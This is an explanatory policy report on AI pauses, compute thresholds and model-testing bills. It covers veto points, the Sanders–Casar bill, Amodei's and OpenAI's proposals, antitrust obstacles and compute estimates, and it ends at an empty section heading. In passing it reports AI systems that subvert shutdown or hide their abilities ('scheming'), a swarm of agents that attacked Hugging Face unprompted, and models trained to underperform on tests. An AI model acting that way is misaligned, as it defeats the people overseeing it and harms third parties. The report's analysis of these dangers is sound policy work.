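# Political feasibility of AI pauses and compute thresholds in the face of national-security arguments

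## The proposals, the people who decide and the two kinds of argument

Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some heads of AI companies have proposed ways to slow or halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems, or to put those systems under special rules. The most common objection in the United States is that Chinese developers will take the lead if American ones hold back. This objection, the China argument for short, is one of several national-security arguments, which are about how a measure would affect a country's power and safety relative to its rivals, whereas safety arguments are about how it would affect the harm that AI systems, or people misusing them, could do to everyone. A proposal's chances depend a good deal on which kind of argument matters more to the people who can block it.

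### Frontier AI and the reason for counting compute

The systems in question are foundation models, general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computation to produce and can power many different applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls the most capable of them "frontier models". The term "frontier AI" also includes the few companies that build such models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China.

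Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The total, called training compute, is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase.

Belfield concedes that regulators would rather go by what a model can do, but often nobody knows that until after training or release. Compute is known earlier because a company has to secure chips for a training run that lasts months. Inspectors can also count chips, and they would have few places to look. Belfield puts the number of companies that matter at five to ten, and many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each dual-use good covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export controls has between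 6 and 59 manufacturers. The case for regulating by compute assumes that more compute remains the main route to better models. Compute would be a much less useful measure if better algorithms needed less of it for the same work, or if developers could spread training over many small sites. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".

Three instruments recur in the proposals. The first is a pause, a temporary halt to training or deploying AI systems above some level. It ends on a set date or when a condition is met, such as a working regulator being in place.

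A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Crossing it is legal but brings duties such as reporting or testing.

A compute cap is an amount of compute that nobody may exceed. A developer that reaches it has to stop, however careful it has been.

A pause on "advanced" AI needs a test of which systems are advanced enough, and that test is often a compute threshold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses one. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released, until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety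 rules. The threshold would therefore act as a cap on training compute during the pause. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, a model from 2023, lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would be above this bill's threshold but below the 10²⁶ that several other proposals use.

### Who can stop a measure

Political feasibility is the chance that a government adopts a measure and keeps it. One way to estimate it is to list the veto points, the stages at which a person or body can stop the measure, and ask what the decision-makers at each one want. A proposal that most voters like can still fail at any veto point.

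In Congress, a bill first goes to committee, where the chair can leave it without a vote. AI touches so many subjects that one bill may fall under several committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) follows a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. If filed as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They split it up, and eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for the most powerful models went to a different committee as the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and outside reviews of frontier developers. A single panel for AI might speed up the process, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a report that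 some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

In the Senate, a minority can filibuster most bills by prolonging debate indefinitely. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes, more than the 56 seats Democrats will hold from January 2027. Sponsors therefore look for a larger bill with enough support to overcome a filibuster and try to attach their proposals to it. They often choose the annual defence bill, and in November members of both parties were trying to use it to limit chip sales to China.

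The president can veto a bill, and only a two-thirds vote in both chambers can override him. In September, President Donald Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Until his term ends in January 2029, a binding restriction needs either his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

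A signed law still depends on the agencies that carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. Such delay weakens a duty to report or test. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, it would instead prolong the pause, because training could not resume until the new department was ready. Agencies can also act without a new law. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

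Courts get involved when somebody sues, and the federal government can join the challenger. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

States have no vote on a federal bill, but they can pass their own AI rules while Congress does nothing, and disagreement over whether those rules should survive can hold up a federal bill. The dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered several agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatened some federal funding. According to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), he presented a single national framework as a way to keep pace with China. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied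 that "an executive order can't block states". Preemption now also divides Trahan and Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has been reworking the bill so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, and by the end of November Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

Presidents can skip most of this process by issuing executive orders, but a successor can cancel an order just as easily. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

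A single person has fewer opportunities to block a law in the European Union than in the United States, because the EU has no filibuster or presidential veto. Only the European Commission, the Union's executive, can formally propose a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, must then agree on the same text. The Council normally needs only a qualified majority, meaning 55 per cent of the states with at least 65 per cent of the population. A regulation such as the EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state, and loosening it takes another Commission proposal and another agreement between Parliament and Council. European rules are therefore slower to make and undo than an American executive order, which a president can issue or revoke after a single election.

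### One measure, defended in two ways

The two kinds of argument lead to different laws on testing models before release. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill rests largely on safety arguments. The first danger it lists is loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its designers did not intend or subverts attempts to shut it down. It also lists "scheming", in which a system hides its real abilities or objectives from its operators. The Energy Department would run the tests. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour). Developers who deployed a model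 without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days the department would have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. It would also have to develop options as drastic as nationalisation in case superintelligence seemed likely.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, began with security concerns. His Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would give the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The bill has no compute threshold. It covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, and a new board would determine how to measure that performance. The NSA would then advise the developer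 on threats to the model and on ways that foreign actors could use it to break into infrastructure, design weapons or extend surveillance. An offender would have seven days to comply before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that a developer could release the model without approval and without fixing problems found by the tests.

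Both bills make testing compulsory, but for different purposes. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has the Energy Department test whether the model itself may be a threat, while Warner's has an intelligence agency look mainly for what a hostile state could do to the model or with it. A test that led Congress to forbid a class of systems would be a success on the safety view. On the security view, testing succeeds when the model is released on time and American networks have their defences ready, and a long delay is a drawback because rivals keep working.

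Few measures rest on only one kind of argument. Hawley and Blumenthal also list weaponisation by foreign adversaries among the dangers they cite, and Hawley's Senate office promoted the bill on grounds of national security as well as civil liberties and labour protections in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). The Congressional Research Service nonetheless sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security.

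Security arguments can also count against testing. Officials grew alarmed in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House prepared an order on testing but dropped plans to sign it in May. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), Trump said he worried that the order would make American companies, under pressure from China, lose their lead. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which allows the government up to 30 days with a model, compared with up to 90 in the earlier version. Some people involved had wanted compulsory testing, but David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, secured a voluntary scheme, Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Under the order, which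 the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of cyber skill. The order also rules out interpreting the scheme as a mandatory licence.

OpenAI went further the same day and called for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that under OpenAI's plan the testers could not block a release, and a developer could ship its model if the testers missed their deadline. OpenAI's plan and Warner's bill are the same on this point.

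### Three meanings of "moratorium"

The word "moratorium" causes confusion in this debate because people use it for three measures with different targets. A moratorium on AI development, such as the Sanders–Casar pause, restrains AI companies. A group called Irreplaceable wants to go further and halt all frontier development, and it models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

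A moratorium on state AI laws restrains regulators by preempting those laws for a limited time. People who favour faster development tend to support it. The Obernolte–Trahan draft contained a three-year version that would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, but not state rules on how people use them.

A moratorium on data centres restricts construction. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop building new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Sanders's Senate office called this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. That description confuses pausing construction with pausing development, since a company could go on training models in the data centres it already has. Opposition to data centres also draws on local complaints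 about electricity and water, so a vote against one is weak evidence of what the voter thinks about superintelligence.

### The position in December 2026

No federal law pauses frontier AI development or puts binding duties on developers above a compute threshold. The heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, and several states have frontier safety laws in force or about to take effect. AP found no consensus in Congress on the core of a federal law or on whether it should override state laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with Trump still in the White House. Bills that have not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders–Casar bill, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in committee.

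## The forms a pause can take

People who support "a pause" may want very different things, because proposals differ on what has to stop, who has to stop it, what ends the halt and who enforces it.

A pause can apply at any stage of developing or using a frontier model. In pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Further training then shapes its behaviour and teaches it skills such as writing software. The developer normally uses the finished model internally before selling access to it, and one of the main internal uses is now research on the next model. A ban on public release alone would therefore leave a company free to use its best model in private, including to build a better one.

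A pause may bind one company, all companies in a country or every developer in the world. It may end on a set date, when a regulator gives approval, or when someone proves that the systems are safe, which might never happen. A government may enforce it with fines and prison sentences, or companies may be left to enforce it themselves.

### Letters and statements

The best-known proposal is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Early signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and to use the time to write shared safety rules. Work on smaller systems could continue. They said governments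 should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs refused, as quoted by Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

No leading lab paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but nobody outside OpenAI could say exactly what that meant, because OpenAI had not published how much compute the model took and the letter proposed no other measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. The AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that talk of hypothetical future minds distracted from harm companies were already doing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

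Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the letter's proposed pause "made little sense" at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what researchers would have done with the extra months. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anybody, so he thinks studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for laboratory research. It is weaker against the letter's other aim of giving governments time to set up regulators, because they could have begun that work regardless of how capable the models were.

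The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 replaced a fixed deadline with two conditions. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks) until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support for doing so. It did not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus or who would enforce the prohibition.

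AI companies' proposals from the summer of 2026 concern the ability to slow down later. In June, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human involvement. It suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the company gave few specifics beyond saying that the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

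In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the United States to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed the letter. The request would not have stopped any work in July, so signing required little of a company. This helps to explain why executives who reject a pause signed it.

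### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) combines its pause at 10²⁵ operations and above with a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to The Standard, the House bill counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the pause by doing the arithmetic in whole numbers. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

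The pause would immediately halt work on almost every current frontier model in the United States. Even retraining a model to fix a security flaw would count as a forbidden modification unless the law made an exception. Companies could still sell models already on the market, build data centres and train smaller systems, which they could use to look for better algorithms.

The bill's effect on finished but unreleased models is harder to predict. It would forbid their deployment, but if "deployment" means only release to customers, a company could still use its newest model for internal research throughout the pause. Casar evidently wants to prevent this. In a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (2026), he said that the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans.

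The pause would last until the new department was ready, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty. A president who wanted to end it would have to build up an agency he might dislike. Developers would still need federal approval to deploy an advanced system after the pause, AP reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

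The ban on superintelligence has no end date, and its scope depends on a few words in the definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. One could argue that the best models of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks. The House bill defines superintelligence more narrowly, as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence.

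Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies would risk what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

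Finally, the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips and related technology abroad. American developers would have to pause first, whether or not any other country agreed to do the same, and diplomacy would follow.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei proposes pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. He gives two reasons for changing his mind since 2023: AI has begun to speed up AI research, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He sets out three steps in his September essay.

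Under Amodei's three-step proposal, each frontier company would first give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they could check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in much the same way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes the condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Amodei would keep restrictions on chip sales and act against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger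 one.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) turns these ideas into five principles for a law: risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

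The most original part is the speed limit, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimates the effect using a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. He finds that a wait beginning in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. If the law covered only "significantly" better models, a company could avoid the wait by releasing many modest updates.

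The fifth principle would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as AP quotes Amodei in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A capability threshold is a measured ability, such as a level of hacking skill, that triggers a rule. Lifland prefers a cap on how much compute companies may use for AI research, because it requires less judgment about whether safeguards are good enough. He sees no way to keep such judgments from being contested while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

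Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his blog thezvi, supports the first three principles but doubts they would force a company to change much. He thinks companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law without being candid. He also says evaluators are not getting the full access Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

### OpenAI's tiered limits

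A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argue that even a system that shares human values could escape human control if nobody understood it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* divides the limits into tiers. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards to pass each capability threshold, and the ceiling could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first tier would depend on whether people can still reliably check what a model is doing (monitorability).

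OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. The measure is precise and easy to compute, but results depend on the test text and on how a developer divides it into units. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki, who had presented the idea on 22 November, acknowledged that labs' figures are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable by reasoning for longer without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone.

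The larger difference from Amodei's plan is in enforcement. Diario TI observes that Altman and Brockman rely on an agreement between labs. They do not propose a verifier, a penalty or a level for the first limit, whereas Amodei wants all three set by law.

| Proposal | What stops | Who is bound | What ends the halt | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | Time: at least six months | Labs, or governments if labs refuse |
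| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus and public support | Unspecified |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Not applicable | International tools still to be built |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Training, modification and new deployment at 10²⁵ operations or more | Developers under US law | A staffed department with rules in place | Federal government |
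| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence | Developers under US law | Nothing | Federal government |
| Waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve future models | US frontier companies | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Federal government |
| Capability thresholds, November 2026 | Training or deployment of models with inadequate safeguards | US frontier companies | Better safety and security | Federal government |
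| OpenAI's tiered limits | Progress past each threshold | Labs that agree | Proof of adequate safeguards | Unspecified |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of one model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, then Anthropic's own judgment | Anthropic |

### The antitrust problem

An agreement among labs to pause may be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading AI companies agreed to delay their next models, customers would have to wait for better products, while the companies would keep their income and save billions of dollars in training costs. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) argues that Anthropic could go on collecting revenue while its competitors stood still. A court may see such an agreement as dominant companies holding back output to protect their position. The Justice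 Department can bring criminal charges for the worst violations, and injured customers or rivals can sue for three times their losses.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court replied that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. In a 1969 case closer to an agreement on AI, the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled. The AI companies would have a better argument, since the carmakers had allegedly delayed a technology that protected the public, but few general counsels would want to test that difference in court.

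Companies can lawfully slow down on their own or lobby together for a law. They can also share test methods, which carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on release dates. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same carries some risk too, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated some public offers about prices as invitations to collude.

A law imposing a waiting period would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, since companies that each obey it are not conspiring. Congress could also grant an exemption. The Defense Production Act already protects some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, though officials would have to argue that slowing AI counts as defence. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. He does not name antitrust, but it is the obvious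 obstacle to his second step and to OpenAI's tiers.

### A six-week delay as a test case

Anthropic's delay shows how hard it can be to tell a pause from ordinary scheduling. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January because it wanted to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). No specific incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress.

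Anthropic stopped one run but continued its other research and set no threshold above which work had to stop, so "pacing" describes this better than "pause". OpenAI came closer to a pause in September, when it suspended training and testing of its most capable models.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Lifland calculates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects this figure is slightly too low. These claims are compatible because Amodei is talking about Anthropic's position among its competitors, while Lifland is talking about how much time everyone else gains. That gain is small because a company that keeps doing research while it waits can start the postponed run with better methods,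 and its rivals do not wait.

Anthropic also adopted a trial version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research intended to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps to it as AI research speeds up, because the wait recurs with each new model. The wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks.

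Outsiders have to take much of Anthropic's delay on trust. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it had put off a pretraining run for "more than a month". *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic released new models on 9 November as usual. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. Embedded evaluators might be able to check both the schedule and these classifications, which is a good reason to settle their access before relying on voluntary delays.

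### Why Amodei rejects a pause, and what his critics reply

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great potential benefits, especially in medicine. He also believes developers can build it safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if the company came to believe otherwise.

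Yet Amodei wants the government to be able to halt work on a dangerous model, so his plan also includes a pause. It differs from the Sanders–Casar bill mainly in what developers may do before the government acts. The bill bars them from training a covered model until the government has written rules. Amodei's plan lets them train until the government finds an unacceptable risk, so training would continue if the agency were slow or reluctant to act.

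On thezvi, Mowshowitz replies that the argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. If not, the case against it has to rest on the benefits of AI and on the claim that it can be built safely, which Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain. Amodei had sounded more open in February 2026, when, according to Sanders's Senate office, he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

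Lifland would reverse Amodei's order. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the danger very small. The American lead, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months most of the time, is too short for a delay of that length, so Lifland thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary.

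## How a compute threshold works and where it fails

The Sanders–Casar pause and Lifland's cap on research compute would both require counting the computing operations a developer uses. These are fairly easy to count, but the total is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and a threshold fixed in law becomes a worse guide each year.

### Estimating training compute

For a language model, the standard estimate is:

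training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. To predict one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

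A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 600 billion operations per token, so it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer aiming for 10²⁶ FLOP would normally enlarge both the model and the text, to about 320 billion parameters and 53 trillion tokens. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula.

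Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations take about 53,000 chip-weeks. Chips in a real training run might average 40 per cent of full speed, so a company would need about 11,000 of them for twelve weeks. An outsider who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can check the company's compute figure without seeing the model or the data.

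There is no standard way to measure training compute, but Heim and Koessler think the details hardly matter when the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold every year. That is reasonable if a developer that crosses the threshold only has to file a report. The details would matter a great deal to a developer at 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP who could go to prison for crossing it.

### Four uses of the same number

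Laws and proposals use compute thresholds to trigger reporting, presume risk, require approval or forbid training. Suppose all four kinds of threshold were set at 10²⁵ operations, and the 100-billion-parameter model had just reached that number.

Under a reporting rule, developers must tell the government about models trained above a compute threshold. Biden's executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and required companies to disclose their training plans, how they protected the weights, and what they found when they tried to make the model misbehave.

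Under a presumption of risk, a developer whose model crosses the threshold takes on extra duties unless it can show that the model does not need them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, but may argue for an exemption.

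An approval rule makes the developer wait for permission, which may not be granted. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed a similar arrangement in which an international authority could inspect projects above a threshold of capability or compute and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would need no licence.

A prohibition at 10²⁵ FLOP stops a training run before it reaches that limit, even if the model is harmless. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" based on this principle, with chips that stop at a set limit and a register of their owners.

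A reporting rule burdens companies far less than a ban at the same threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million, and about $70 million for 10²⁶. A company that can spend $7 million on a run can afford to report it, but a ban on every run above 10²⁵ operations would take away the frontier companies' main business.

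Mistakes also do more harm as the rule gets stricter. A reporting rule that covers a harmless model creates some needless paperwork, while a ban prevents whatever good the model might have done. Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure should trigger only light, reversible duties, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. The Sanders–Casar bill does the opposite, since its prohibition starts at a tenth of the compute that triggered reporting under Biden's order. Its supporters could answer that the pause is temporary and that models have become far more dangerous since 2023. Those may be good reasons for a strict law, but the evidence of greater danger comes from what models can do, and compute figures add little to it.

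### The case for compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because each link between the two is loose: more compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean greater risk. They defend it as a first filter that picks out the models worth testing. The tests then determine what the developer has to do.

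Compute works well as a threshold because it is known before training begins and is hard to game to stay below the limit. A developer that cuts compute and changes nothing else gets a worse model, but it can train a model to do badly on a particular test with little other loss. Cloud companies' billing records can confirm how much compute a developer used. Because compute costs money, the duties fall on companies that can afford them.

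Regulators use filters like this elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Everyone can tell from the number which companies must do the assessments, although a platform doesn't suddenly become dangerous at that size.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a new danger will probably appear first in a model above the threshold, because the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. If so, the threshold gives governments a warning even though it will miss smaller models that acquire the same ability later.

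Regulators mostly rely on developers to report how much compute they used. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the United States nor Britain had set up an independent technical means of checking those reports. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of trials, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who is trying to hide the training.

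### Hooker's case against thresholds

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of Cohere, a company that sells its own language models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to be useful. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turns the essay into advice for policymakers.

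Much of the evidence against compute thresholds is about small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The difference in size overstates the problem for compute thresholds, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so a model over 20 times smaller used only about five times less compute. A fivefold reduction within a year from better data and methods is still large, and it supports Hooker's broader point that what a given amount of compute means changes quickly.

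Hooker also observes that neither the US nor the EU had explained why it chose its threshold, 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ respectively. Either choice would have been hard to justify, because researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall with more compute but have a poor record of predicting when it will acquire a specific skill. Some harms, such as leaking private information from the training text, also occur in models trained with far less compute than either threshold.

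Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a threshold, which is to serve as a first filter. They argue that other rules can address privacy and discrimination in models of any size, and that a filter can misjudge many models as long as tests follow. This is a good defence of reporting rules and of presumptions that a developer can rebut, but not of a ban, which has no later tests to correct the threshold's errors.

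### How a fixed number decays

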